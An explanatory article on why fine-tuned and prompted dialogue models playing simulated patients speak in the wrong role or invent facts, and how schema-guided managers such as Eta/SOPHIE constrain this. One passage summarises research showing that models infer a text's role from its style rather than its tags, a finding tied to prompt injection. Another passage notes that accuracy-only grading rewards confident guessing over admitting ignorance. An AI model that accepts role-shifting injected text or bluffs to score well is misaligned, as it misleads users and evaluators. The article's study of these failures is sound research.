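# Role confusion and invented content in fine-tuned dialogue models, and whether schema-guided designs prevent them

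## The two failures and the two kinds of dialogue system

A dialogue system is a program that holds a conversation with a person, in writing or aloud. Some dialogue systems play a character, such as a shopkeeper in a game, a pupil for a trainee teacher, or a patient for a trainee doctor. Builders make these characters in two broad ways. They can train a neural network on human conversations and let it compose every reply, or they can write a plan for the conversation beforehand and have the program follow it. People who favor written plans complain mainly that a network loses track of whom it is playing and that it makes things up.

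A hypothetical example shows both failures. A program plays a woman with lung cancer who has come to hear the results of a scan. Her written case mentions worsening pain, a painkiller and a course of radiation. The doctor asks how she has been since the last visit, and she answers as if she were the doctor: "The scan shows that the tumor has grown, so I'd like to go over your options with you." The doctor then asks how she coped with treatment, and she describes immunotherapy that is not in her case: "The immunotherapy in the spring was the worst of it. I slept for days."

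The first answer is *role confusion*, a reply that only the other participant could appropriately give. Such a reply can still be true; if the scan does show growth, the program has stated a fact in the doctor's voice. The second answer is *invented content*, a statement that nothing in the program's given facts, sources or case description supports, though it is the sort of thing a patient would say. If the patient had said earlier that radiation was her only treatment, the second answer would also be a *self-contradiction*, a statement that conflicts with something the same speaker said before or with the speaker's given description.

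Researchers have studied role confusion under other names. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, call it mistaken identity. Their examples come from a fantasy role-playing game, where a model playing a kitchen helper tells a hunter that it is "just a poor hunter". Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, had language models bargain with each other. In one conversation, the hotel customer tells the hotel's agent that it has saved the offer and asks whether it can assist with anything else. These are slightly different mistakes. The helper says something untrue about itself. The customer takes on the hotel's job by offering assistance, though its remark about saving the offer may well be true, since the customer programs had a tool for storing offers. Shuster and colleagues regard mistaken identity as a class of contradiction, which fits the helper's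 mistake better than the customer's.

Current practice mostly treats role confusion and invented content as separate failures. Shekkizhar and colleagues told their human reviewers to look for abandoned roles and to disregard requirements that a model had invented, or "hallucinated". In *MentalHospital* (2026), a test environment for psychiatric interviews, the simulated patient's instructions forbid switching into the doctor's role and separately forbid fabricating facts or diagnoses.

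Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measure self-contradiction in three ways, with a language model as judge. The first score is the share of a character's lines that fit its written description. The second is the share that conflict with none of the character's earlier lines. The third uses questions about the character, such as whether a patient is at ease in crowds, and counts how often the answer implied by the conversation so far matches the one in the description. A character can contradict itself without contradicting its description. For example, a patient whose case doesn't mention children can mention two sons and later say she has none. When two statements conflict, at least one must be invented, because a coherent case cannot support both. But a character can make up an entire medical history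 without contradicting itself, so a test for contradictions alone will miss a good deal of invention.

Role confusion is sometimes hard to identify. Some lines fit either speaker, as Shuster and colleagues found with greetings and with pairs such as a priest and a priestess. In a medical consultation both parties share knowledge, and Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that this ordinary cooperation can look like role confusion. A well-read patient, for example, may name a drug's side effects while staying in role. Other faults are neither role confusion nor invented content. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety in behavior as the most common problems when language models play patients. A simulated patient who recites her whole record at the first question stays in role and invents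 nothing, but gives the doctor poor practice.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, a set of lecture slides, uses the example "Thanks for all the", after which the model assigns some probability to "fish" and some to every other word in its vocabulary. To write a reply, the program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and carries on until the network produces a marker for the end of the turn. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

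P(reply | conversation) = P(t₁ | conversation) × P(t₂ | conversation, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | conversation, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

where t₁ to tₙ are the reply's tokens.

The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large body of text, and each error slightly adjusts its internal numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, treat this stage as the source of most of what such models learn. *Fine-tuning* trains the same network further on a smaller set of examples, here dialogues of one kind. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained a conversational model on 147 million exchanges from Reddit comment threads and released it for others to adapt. Kane, Giugno and colleagues (2022), in *A Flexible Schema-Guided Dialogue Management Framework*, later fine-tuned it on transcripts of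 people acting as cancer patients, to compare it with SOPHIE, their own scripted virtual patient.

A system of this kind is an *end-to-end model*, a single network that maps the conversation so far directly to the next reply, with no separate plan or store of facts. In one of the failures in Shuster and colleagues' paper, such a model was playing a guest who meets a thief in a barn, and it announced that it was the thief. At the point of the mistake, the network gave "thief" a probability of 0.39 and "guest" 0.23. The model's assigned role was in the input as ordinary text, and the system had no second component that could check the word against that role.

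The other common way to give a network a role is a *prompt*, a set of written instructions placed ahead of the conversation. A prompt changes the text the network continues but not the network's internal numbers. The patient prompt in *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of programs that explain discharge instructions, lists a diagnosis, medication and allergies, followed by rules to stay a patient, avoid clinical or teaching language, and answer only what is asked. A general chat model that gets its role this way, without further training for it, is a *prompted model*. Many recent simulated patients are prompted models. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a tool whose builders picked a voice version of GPT-4o because it followed role instructions consistently. A prompted model is still one network continuing a text, so an objection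 to end-to-end models as such would also apply to it.

### Patterns, plans and schemas

The older dialogue systems follow hand-written rules. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords, changing "my" to "your", and fitting the user's words into a prepared sentence. PARRY, Kenneth Colby's program of the early 1970s, already simulated a patient, a man with paranoia. It kept running values for fear and anger, and would not discuss the Mafia when the fear value rose too high.

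Later systems divided the work among three components. *Schema-Guided Paradigm for Zero-Shot Dialog* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2021) describes the usual pipeline, in which one component interprets what the user said, a second decides what to do next, and a third words the reply. In plan-based systems such as RavenClaw (2009), the second component reads from a task specification that a designer can replace without changing the rest of the system.

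A *schema* is a looser kind of plan. Kane and colleagues trace the idea to the 1970s work of Marvin Minsky, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who treated it as a set of expectations about an object or event. Once enough of these expectations match, a program can infer the others. For example, someone who sits down in a restaurant and reads the menu will probably order. A *dialogue schema* is an explicit description of how a certain kind of conversation is expected to go, including its participants, steps, conditions and goals. Such a schema might describe a patient asking what her test results mean, the doctor answering, and the patient reacting.

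People rarely answer in the words a designer expected, so such a system has to simplify their answers. *Dialogue Design and Management for Multi-Session Casual Conversation with Older Adults* (Razavi, Ali and colleagues, 2019) describes LISSA, an on-screen companion from the same university group as SOPHIE. When LISSA asks one user for a favorite ice cream, the user rambles through several flavors before more or less settling on coffee. Hand-written patterns turn a reply like that into a *gist clause*, a short sentence that makes sense without its context (here, something like "My favorite ice cream is coffee"). LISSA then replies that coffee ice cream is pretty tasty.

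### Two meanings of "schema-guided"

Much of the literature on "schema-guided dialogue" is about *slot schemas*, which define the fields a program may fill in but not how a conversation unfolds or who the speakers are. They developed from the frame, which the Stanford course slides *Chatbots and Dialogue Systems* (2021) illustrate with a flight booking. The frame lists *slots* such as origin, destination and departure date, each with a type of value and a question to elicit it. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*, Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019) turned this into a description that any online service could supply to a virtual assistant. Their schema lists the things a service can do, the slots it accepts, the permitted values for slots with a fixed set of options, and the slots the assistant must fill before it calls the service. For example, a restaurant service might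 refuse a search by date unless the user has also given a location. The term is still used in this sense, and *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) links it to a current standard for describing tools to language models.

Mehri and Eskenazi's schemas fall between the two senses. Each schema is a graph of the steps in one task. To give a bank balance, for example, the system asks for an account number and a PIN, and if the customer has forgotten either, it asks security questions instead. The graph is a narrow plan for a conversation, but a neural network matches the dialogue to it, whereas SOPHIE and LISSA relied on hand-written patterns.

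Because both kinds of system are called schema-guided, a reader could easily take results for one as support for the other. Kane and colleagues explain clearly that their schemas describe events, unlike slot-value pairs and conversation graphs, but their introduction also cites the slot and graph papers as showing that a schema-guided approach is effective. Those results give very little support for a scripted patient. Mehri and Eskenazi measured whether a model chose the right next step in tasks it had not trained on, and used only the dialogues in which the customer cooperated. Each step had its own prepared wording, with blanks for details such as a date. A booking system built like that has hardly any opportunity to start talking like the customer, so a good score does not show whether a schema keeps a character in role.

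### Virtual patients and the claim to be judged

A *standardized patient* is a person trained to act out a medical case so that clinicians can practice. Bad conversations about serious illness are common. *Validating a virtual human and automated feedback system* (Haut, Wohn and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which 60% of people with late-stage cancer left the doctor's office without fully understanding their prognosis. It also reports that low-cost remedies such as training videos have had little effect, while courses with standardized patients are workable and many medical schools use them. But the supply of standardized patients is limited, and *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) lists high costs, a narrow demographic range, and the fatigue and inconsistency that come from performing distressing roles repeatedly.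 A virtual standardized patient is a program that plays the same role and is available at any hour.

Both failures are also unusually easy to detect when a model plays a patient. Doctor and patient know different things and do different work, so a swap of roles is usually noticeable, and every statement can be checked against a written case. In *CP-Env* (2025), a simulated hospital for testing language models as doctors, the patient model receives the medical history and examination findings but no laboratory results or final diagnosis. If it quotes a blood count that nobody has mentioned, it has invented the figure. These errors also harm training. If a simulated patient announces her own prognosis, the trainee no longer has to work it out. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a medical AI trains on patients played by Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a patient's mistake can affect what the medical AI learns.

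Cancer consultations are a hard test of whether a model keeps to its role. In an ordinary history-taking interview, the doctor asks and the patient answers, and Kane and colleagues note that earlier virtual patients mostly handled only that. Their patient also asks questions about what lies ahead, so whether a sentence is a question is a less reliable clue to who should be saying it.

Kane and colleagues' fine-tuned DialoGPT sometimes acted as the doctor, which they related to the tendency of end-to-end models to "hallucinate false or contradictory knowledge". They thought their own system got better ratings because people could design its rules and replies for one particular character. The 2023 paper on SOPHIE gives a similar reason for avoiding large language models, which might go "off the rails" and would be hard to control.

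These remarks combine two claims, that end-to-end models have these failures by nature and that schemas prevent them. Either could be true without the other. "By nature" might mean only that a network trained solely on dialogue will show both failures, which tests of a few fine-tuned models could establish. Or it might mean that no training or instruction will remove the failures as long as a single network maps conversation to reply. This second reading is much stronger, and it also covers the prompted models that the 2022 comparison left out.

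Whether schema-guided designs prevent these failures is also hard to judge, because in 2022 people wrote both SOPHIE's schemas and her replies. If she never speaks as the doctor, the schema may be the reason, or it may simply be that nobody wrote her a doctor's line. Designs that keep the schema but let a language model word the replies, as the 2025 version of SOPHIE does at least in part, make it easier to tell these two explanations apart.

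## Why training on dialogue leaves the role and the facts unsecured

Fine-tuning adjusts a network so that the replies in its training dialogues become more probable. For a reply of n tokens, training tries to reduce a quantity called the *loss*:

loss = −[log P(t₁ | conversation) + log P(t₂ | conversation, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | conversation, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

A token to which the network assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, and an unlikely token adds a lot. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define the pretraining objective as the average of this sum over the training text, and extend it to question-response pairs. No term in the sum checks who is speaking or compares a statement with a case file or with the world, so role and truth affect the loss only through the probability of the words that the speakers actually said.

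This does give training some influence over the role. If all the target replies come from patients, any probability the network gives to a doctor's line leaves less for the correct reply, which raises the loss. But the increase in loss can be very small.

Researchers usually report the loss as *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Kane and colleagues reported a perplexity of 6.53 for their fine-tuned DialoGPT, which means that the network was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.53 equally likely tokens each time. The average loss is then ln 6.53, or about 1.88 *nats* (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) per token, and the total for a 15-token reply is about 28 nats. Suppose a second network is identical except that it gives 5% of its probability to replies in the doctor's voice. Every proper patient reply keeps 95% of its former probability, so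 its total loss rises by −ln 0.95, which is about 0.05 nats, or 0.2%. Perplexity would rise from 6.53 to 6.55, but if the program drew replies in proportion to their probability, one in twenty would be out of role. Even if half the replies were in the doctor's voice, perplexity would reach only 6.84.

The 5% is made up for the example, but Shuster and colleagues saw something similar when they lengthened their model's input from 128 to 1,024 tokens so that the description of its role would always fit. Perplexity improved from 12.64 to 12.43. Over a 15-token reply, that lowers the loss by about a quarter of a nat, five times what role-swapping adds in the example. But people who talked to the model flagged mistaken identity in 7.35% of its replies, up from 6.45%. With 100 conversations per model, the rise could be due to chance, but the model showed no visible improvement in keeping to its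 role.

They also tried adding the missing term for the speaker, by training a model to identify who said a line as well as to continue the dialogue. The model learned to pick the right character out of 427 about 87% of the time, but still mistook its own identity in 10% of its replies. So the missing term can't be the whole explanation, because a network can have information about who is speaking without using it when it writes.

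### How the other speaker's lines get in

An end-to-end model receives both speakers' turns as one string of text. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned their model to produce only patients' turns, but the doctors' turns were still in its input. In testing, they gave it the patient's last line and the doctor's answer, separated only by end-of-turn markers. Nothing in such a string identifies the next speaker, so the model has to infer this from the content and order of the turns.

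A network can predict nearly every token well and still produce a reply that belongs to the wrong speaker, because often only a word or two depends on who is speaking. Shuster and colleagues describe a sea witch and a mermaid who meet on a beach. Their speaker-identifying classifier was close to undecided after the opening "Hey there", but more than 99% confident once the next word was "Mermaid". If the greeting had named the sea witch instead, it would have belonged to the mermaid. Similarly, in a consultation, changing "we should talk about your options" to "we should talk about my options" changes who is likely to be speaking.

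The words that determine which character a model speaks as are also easy to copy from its partner. Shuster and colleagues mapped which parts of the input their model drew on for one reply. Most of the weight was on input words that also appeared in the reply, and almost none was on the characters' names. This is a single example, but it fits the case of the model that was playing a kitchen helper and began speaking as a hunter after talking to one.

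After pretraining, developers also train general chat models to be helpful assistants, a stage known as *post-training*. This makes the models more likely to offer help, but a simulated patient or customer is supposed to need it. In a clinic, the assistant's manner also resembles the doctor's. DialoGPT had no assistant training, so post-training cannot explain why the 2022 model sometimes acted as the doctor.

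### What researchers have found inside the networks

As a network processes text, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which it revises layer by layer. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for a direction in these numbers that separates a user from an assistant. They took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, spread evenly over 24 kinds of topic, and had a model reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. Another model screened out reflections that failed to take the assigned side. Because the paired reflections concern the same conversation, subtracting one from the other should cancel the subject matter and leave the role. The average difference is the *user role vector*:

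v = average over conversations of [h(reflection as user) − h(reflection as assistant)]

where h stands for the activations at a chosen layer, on the first token of the reflection. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, which researchers call *steering*, should then make it write more like a user.

In Qwen 3.5 9B, the main test model, steering with the vector made the output more like a user's writing. Given the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model wrote a formal request about reviewing the manual and organizing the parts. With steering, it wrote a casual greeting and a request for help. At one of the most responsive layers, steering raised the average score for user-like style from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. The vector also pointed away from most of the assistant-like traits examined,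 such as cooperativeness, though only modestly.

Jeong and colleagues then tracked the model's activation along the user direction through 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. The activation declined as the conversations went on, under all four kinds of prompt they tried. Prompts with demographic details produced a higher average but a steeper decline. In another set of simulated conversations, the same activation correlated with similarity to real users at 0.43, or 0.31 after adjusting for length. A decline in activation is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how many replies are in the wrong role, and most of this evidence comes from one fairly small model.

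In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in a small Google model and confirmed their main findings on a second one. They compared the default assistant with four assigned characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with the characters in stories the model wrote. They broke the model's activations into *features*, directions that often correspond to something a person can name. At each of the three layers they studied, the assigned characters shared 24 to 44 features with the assistant, while the stories shared 1 to 7. When the researchers strengthened one feature, the characters kept their identities but repeatedly asked whether they could help, like the hotel customer in the bargaining study. A model that plays a patient may therefore keep more of the assistant than a model that writes a story about one, though the study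 did not test patients.

Chat models are given *role tags*, labels that mark each stretch of text as the user's, the assistant's and so on. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect which role the model assigns to a text. They found that models infer the role more from the text's style than from its tag. If the same holds for characters, a model that is simulating a patient and lapses once into clinical prose could be more likely to continue as the clinician.

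Tags still have some effect. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same neutral description in a conversation as the assistant's message, the user's message or the builder's instructions. In 13 of 25 models, the activations distinguished the assistant's message from the other two, which Li and colleagues call a *self-index*. Seven of the 13 could also identify their own messages, and no model without a self-index could. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, attributed a message to itself with probability 0.77 when the message had the assistant's tag and at most 0.07 otherwise. These findings are compatible with the role-probe results, because a neutral description has little style to compete with the tag.

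Qwen3.8-27B has the self-index, but two earlier models with the same architecture lack it. Li and colleagues conjecture that it comes from training that rewards a model for keeping its own records apart from everyone else's. The difference between models that share an architecture counts against the claim that end-to-end models inherently lose track of the speaker. But the self-index only separates the model's messages from other people's. A simulated patient usually writes in the assistant's slot, so the self-index would identify a line as the model's own but not as something a patient would say.

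### Where invented details come from

A standardized patient answers questions from a case she has studied. When asked when the pain began, she says "in March" because that is the date given in the case. The transcript includes her answer but not the case. A network trained on such transcripts can learn to answer this question with a month, but it can't learn which month is correct because its input doesn't include that information. Training still pushes it to name a month as readily as someone who knows the case.

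Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyze this problem with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A network learns from recordings that leave out what the expert knew. It finds that the expert opens each box half the time, and that the opened box always contains the prize. Both are correct as predictions about the expert. But if the network now chooses a box itself, it can only pick at random, and it then predicts the prize with certainty. With a for the chosen box and θ for the box that holds the prize:

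- when the expert chooses, P(θ = a | a) = 1
- when the network chooses, P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2

where do(a) means that the choice was made without knowledge of θ. The network applies the expert's formula to its own choice, and so takes its own output as evidence about something hidden. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) extends the argument to language models, since the people who wrote their training text relied partly on information that the models cannot access.

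For a simulated patient, the hidden information is the patient's case. Once the model has written that immunotherapy in the spring was the worst part, the most likely continuations are what a patient who had that treatment would say, including complaints of tiredness and perhaps a rash, even if the case includes no immunotherapy.

In the game, the two formulas agree and the delusion disappears if the network's input includes the prize's location. A builder can apply much the same remedy by putting the written case in the model's input. Kane and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model only the preceding lines of dialogue, so it had no written case to take the facts from. But a written case helps only with the facts it contains, and a doctor can always ask about something it leaves out.

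Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a more general argument about false statements. They point out that anyone can use a language model to judge whether a statement is valid, by accepting it when its probability is above a threshold. They then imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and prove that a model that does badly on this test must also generate errors:

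error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, compares how much probability the model and the training text each give to the statements above the threshold. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so V/E is tiny, and ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. That leaves the misjudgment rate, which is high for facts that follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if its training text had no mistakes.

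Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. They suggest that tests state a penalty for errors. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

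*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, adds an experiment with 4,326 factual questions. Each of four models answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, this method reduced false statements but also lowered the share of correct answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring deducted a point for each error, the method raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

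The argument about rare facts applies only loosely to a simulated patient. A person's birthday is the same in every text, but the date when the pain began differs from transcript to transcript, so the missing case explains the invention better than rarity does. Fine-tuning may make this worse, since experiments cited by Kalai and colleagues found that training on new facts eventually raises the rate of false statements. The argument about grading probably applies in a different form, since people who rate simulated patients may well prefer "it started in March" to "I couldn't tell you", and a real patient would often know. Kalai and colleagues also exempt fiction from their call to end confident falsehoods, and playing a patient is a kind of fiction.

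### Whether role confusion is a form of hallucination

Kane and colleagues treated their model's doctor-like replies as part of a general tendency to hallucinate. This view has some merit, because role confusion and invented content both come from a network that continues text plausibly, under an objective that does not single out either one. The theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* allows any set of errors, so the set could include every reply in the wrong role.

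But the same theory also suggests why role confusion and invented content should be treated separately. Its bound is high for arbitrary facts, where the needed information is missing, and low for things with a learnable pattern, such as spelling. Matching a line to its speaker is mostly a matter of learning a pattern. The best classifier in Shuster and colleagues' paper picked the right one of two speakers about 90% of the time, even though some lines fit either character.

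Role confusion looks more like another error that Kalai and colleagues discuss. An old type of language model predicted each word from only the previous two. It would therefore continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, and would choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error. Similarly, a better network could in principle stop producing the doctor's lines, but no network can recover a date it was never given.

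Experiments also show that a model can misidentify who wrote a message and still read its contents accurately. Li and colleagues edited the self-index, giving a model's own message the values it would have had as a user's message. In all seven configurations they tested, the model no longer identified the message as its own, but it still correctly answered at least 93% of questions asking for the last number in the message or for an unrelated product.

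A model that holds its role better can also portray its character less faithfully. When Jeong and colleagues steered a simulated pupil in math tutoring toward the user role, its writing became more like a real pupil's. But the share of its messages that contained mistakes rose from 12.7% to 24.7%, compared with 9.7% for real pupils. Stronger steering also made the model express its assigned profile less distinctly. One of Shuster and colleagues' remedies checks the speaker while the model is writing a reply. It reduced mistaken identity from 6.45% to 4.27% of replies, but the share of replies with no faults also fell, from 76.0% to 73.9%. Neither result measures invented content alone, and the drop in fault-free replies is small. Still, both show that fixing the role does not guarantee that the rest of the performance improves.

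Giving the patient model the complete case to keep it from inventing facts can create role confusion. The case may include a diagnosis that the patient has not yet heard. If the model announces it, the statement is true and the case supports it, but only the doctor should have made it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes a test for this kind of leak that uses pairs of scenes differing only in one fact hidden from the character. The fact names an object and a place. The score is the rate at which replies mention their own scene's fact minus the rate at which they mention the other scene's, so lucky guesses cancel out. The simulated hospital *CP-Env* prevents the patient model from leaking diagnoses by withholding them from it.

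### What the theory leaves open

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. The proof rests on the limits of computation, so it would apply equally to a hand-written program that had to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Their example is a program that answers from a fixed list and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never states a falsehood. A scripted patient works in much the same way. But a network that has learned when to abstain could also avoid false statements, so the argument doesn't show that a script is necessary.

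These results also give little indication of how often a particular system fails. The bound on errors assumes that a model's probabilities match its training text, and post-training can break that match. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the original paper, co-author Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". There is no comparable estimate for role confusion. The worked example shows that a 5% rate would add very little to the loss, but a 0.1% rate would add even less. The objective doesn't determine where between them a trained network will end up, so someone has to measure the rate by counting replies.

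## How a schema-guided dialogue manager works and what it guarantees

Such a count may seem unnecessary for a scripted patient, since her script contains no doctor's lines. SOPHIE is a good test of this argument because her developers have described her program in detail.

### From LISSA to Eta

That program is Eta, a *dialogue manager*, the part of a system that decides what to do next. It grew out of LISSA, whose first version let students practice for speed dating while a hidden person chose its lines. *Managing Casual Spoken Dialogue Using Flexible Schemas* describes how Razavi, Schubert and colleagues used transcripts from 23 students to write the rules for an automatic version. Its schemas already had the same basic pattern as SOPHIE's: the agent asks something, the user replies, and the agent reacts. Versions for teenagers with autism and for older adults followed. *A Virtual Conversational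 Agent for Teens with Autism* (2018) describes smaller *sub-schemas* that the program can insert into the main plan to make the conversation more spontaneous.

Eta's machinery is not specific to any one character. To make a new character, a designer supplies schemas and patterns, and can reuse some from earlier characters. In *Schema-Based Dialogue Management*, Kane (2024) used Eta for SOPHIE and for an agent that teaches people to build an arch from blocks on a table.

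### What a schema contains

SOPHIE's main schema lists the topics she will normally raise, in order, and each topic has a schema of its own. The one for her test results, which Kane and colleagues give as their example, amounts to this in plain English:

- Header: the patient asks the doctor about her test results.
- Goal: the patient wants to know what her test results mean.
- Episode 1: the patient asks the doctor some version of "What do my test results mean?"
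- Episode 2: the doctor replies to episode 1.
- Episode 3: the patient reacts to episode 2.

The original schema is written in Episodic Logic, a formal notation close to English, and assigns each episode to "me" (the patient) or "you" (the doctor). Eta can carry out only the patient's episodes and has to wait for the doctor's, so the schema determines whose turn it is. The fine-tuned DialoGPT had to infer this from the text. But the schema doesn't check the content of the lines. If a designer typed "The scan shows that the tumor has grown" into one of the patient's episodes, SOPHIE would say it.

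A schema can also state fixed facts about the participants, such as that the user is a doctor, and conditions that should hold throughout, such as that the patient has cancer. Other sections cover what must be true beforehand, what should be true afterwards, and what should trigger the schema. Designers can attach numbers between 0 and 1 to some of these entries. If a precondition has a *necessity* of 1, the schema cannot start without it, whereas a necessity of 0.5 only makes the schema a less favored choice when the condition fails. A *certainty* determines how long the program waits for an expected event before it moves on. In the version that Kane describes, the wait in seconds is

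T = −30 × ln(1 − c)

where c is the certainty. The program waits about 15 seconds at a certainty of 0.4, about 69 seconds at 0.9, and indefinitely at 1.

Eta records the conversation in a *fact store* as it proceeds. One part of the store contains facts that are currently true and known to both speakers, another contains past events, and a third contains general knowledge. For example, Eta might record that the doctor has replied to the question about the test results. Once Eta has planned its next turn, it removes that reply from the current facts but keeps it in the record of past events.

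### How Eta reads the doctor's words

Eta looks for expected combinations of words and reduces what it finds to a gist clause. The patterns are arranged in a *transduction tree*, with general patterns at the top and more specific ones below. In one of Kane's examples, the agent asks how the user likes the local weather, and the user says, "We get a lot of rain during the spring." The agent's own question leads the program to the trees for talk about weather, one of which contains this pattern:

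(0 get 2 lot 2 .RAIN 0)

Here 0 stands for any number of words, 2 for at most two words, and .RAIN for any word the designers have tagged as related to rain. The user's sentence fits, so a lower branch looks for a season, finds "spring", and fills a template to produce the gist clause "The weather where I live is rainy during spring." When a branch fails, the program tries the next one at the same level, and if none of those works, it backs up a level.

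The tags let one pattern cover many wordings, and a word can inherit them. In LISSA, "astrophysics" also counts as physics and as a challenging course, so a comment about difficult subjects can apply to it without a pattern that mentions astrophysics.

The previous question is important because people leave so much out of their answers. In an example from *Novel Computational Linguistic Measures, Dialogue System and the Development of SOPHIE* (Ali, Sen and colleagues, 2020), SOPHIE asks whether she should take stronger pain medication and the doctor says "Yes." Eta expands this to "I think you should take stronger pain medication," so it can choose a reaction without going back to the question. In their work with older adults, Razavi and colleagues note that a question, answer and reaction in this form hardly depend on the rest of the conversation, so designers can move them from one casual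 dialogue to another.

Covering a medical conversation takes many patterns. A later scripted version of SOPHIE, with four practice sessions, has roughly 1,700 at the top level alone. Its 37 trees for particular topics average about 28 top-level patterns each, and its general trees for off-topic remarks have 265 patterns for statements and 442 for questions.

### One sentence from start to finish

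In a pilot conversation, SOPHIE said she had looked over her scan results but didn't understand them, and asked what they meant. The trainee playing the doctor said there was bad news and added, "It looks like the cancer has grown and spread." Eta handles a reply like this in roughly these steps.

1. Speech recognition turns the trainee's words into text. A long enough silence marks the end of the turn.
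2. SOPHIE's last question, in its short form "What do my test results mean?", leads the program to the trees for test results. A pattern such as (0 cancer 3 spread 0) would match the trainee's sentence, because only three words separate "cancer" from "spread". The template at the end of the branch then produces a gist clause, "Your cancer has spread."
3. Eta adds to the fact store that the doctor has replied. The later version also applies about 200 rules for what a gist clause implies. From this one, they infer that the doctor was explicit and that SOPHIE has learned something about her condition.
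4. The *planner* keeps track of the current place in the plan, which is now at episode 2, the doctor's reply. It finds the matching fact, links episode 2 to that particular reply, and moves on to episode 3, SOPHIE's reaction.
5. Another transduction tree takes the gist clause and selects either a written line or a sub-schema. In the pilot, SOPHIE answered that these were not the words she had wanted to hear, that the pain had made her fear the worst, and that she wanted to know what it all meant for her.

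The planner also uses the goals. If the doctor explains the results before SOPHIE asks, her goal is already met and the planner can skip the topic. If a schema ends with its goal unmet, the planner can try another response, start a sub-schema, or move on.

Sub-schemas are especially useful when the doctor takes the lead. If the doctor asks where it hurts, the program can insert a short exchange in which SOPHIE says the pain is in her chest and waits for a response. The later version has 103 of these sub-schemas. In 66, SOPHIE makes a statement, and in 37 she asks a question.

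### When no pattern matches

In another pilot conversation, the trainee told SOPHIE in one long sentence that the cancer had not responded to treatment and that there might be no further treatment to shrink the tumor. None of the patterns matched, so Eta had no gist clause and used a stock request for clarification. SOPHIE said she was having trouble understanding and asked to hear it again more clearly. The trainee then said that the radiation had not been entirely successful and that the tumor had not shrunk. This matched, and SOPHIE replied that she wasn't surprised, since her pain had been getting worse, and asked how long she had left. The conversation recovered, but the simpler version left out the worst news, that there might be no more treatment.

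Asking the user to rephrase can also fail. When one trainee offered to go over the scan, SOPHIE asked for a different phrasing. The trainee rephrased the offer, SOPHIE failed to interpret it again, and the trainee repeated the same words. After the third failure, SOPHIE suggested that they come back to it later. Kane and colleagues note that requests for clarification were especially frustrating after a long explanation.

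Eta's other fallback is a default reaction, a vague line written for the current schema that moves the conversation along. In one conversation, SOPHIE said she was scared of getting worse and not being there for her family. The trainee responded sympathetically, "I hear that family is very important to you." Eta found no gist clause in this response and used the default, so SOPHIE replied, "I suppose these things can be hard to predict."

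### Whether a scripted patient can break role

If the program outputs only lines that people wrote for the patient, and each line is something a patient could say, then it never speaks as the doctor, even in response to questions that nobody tested. Similarly, if its writers checked every statement in the script against the case, the program cannot output an unsupported statement. Testing could not establish either guarantee for a neural network, which gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sentence. A reviewer can also read the whole script before any trainee uses it.

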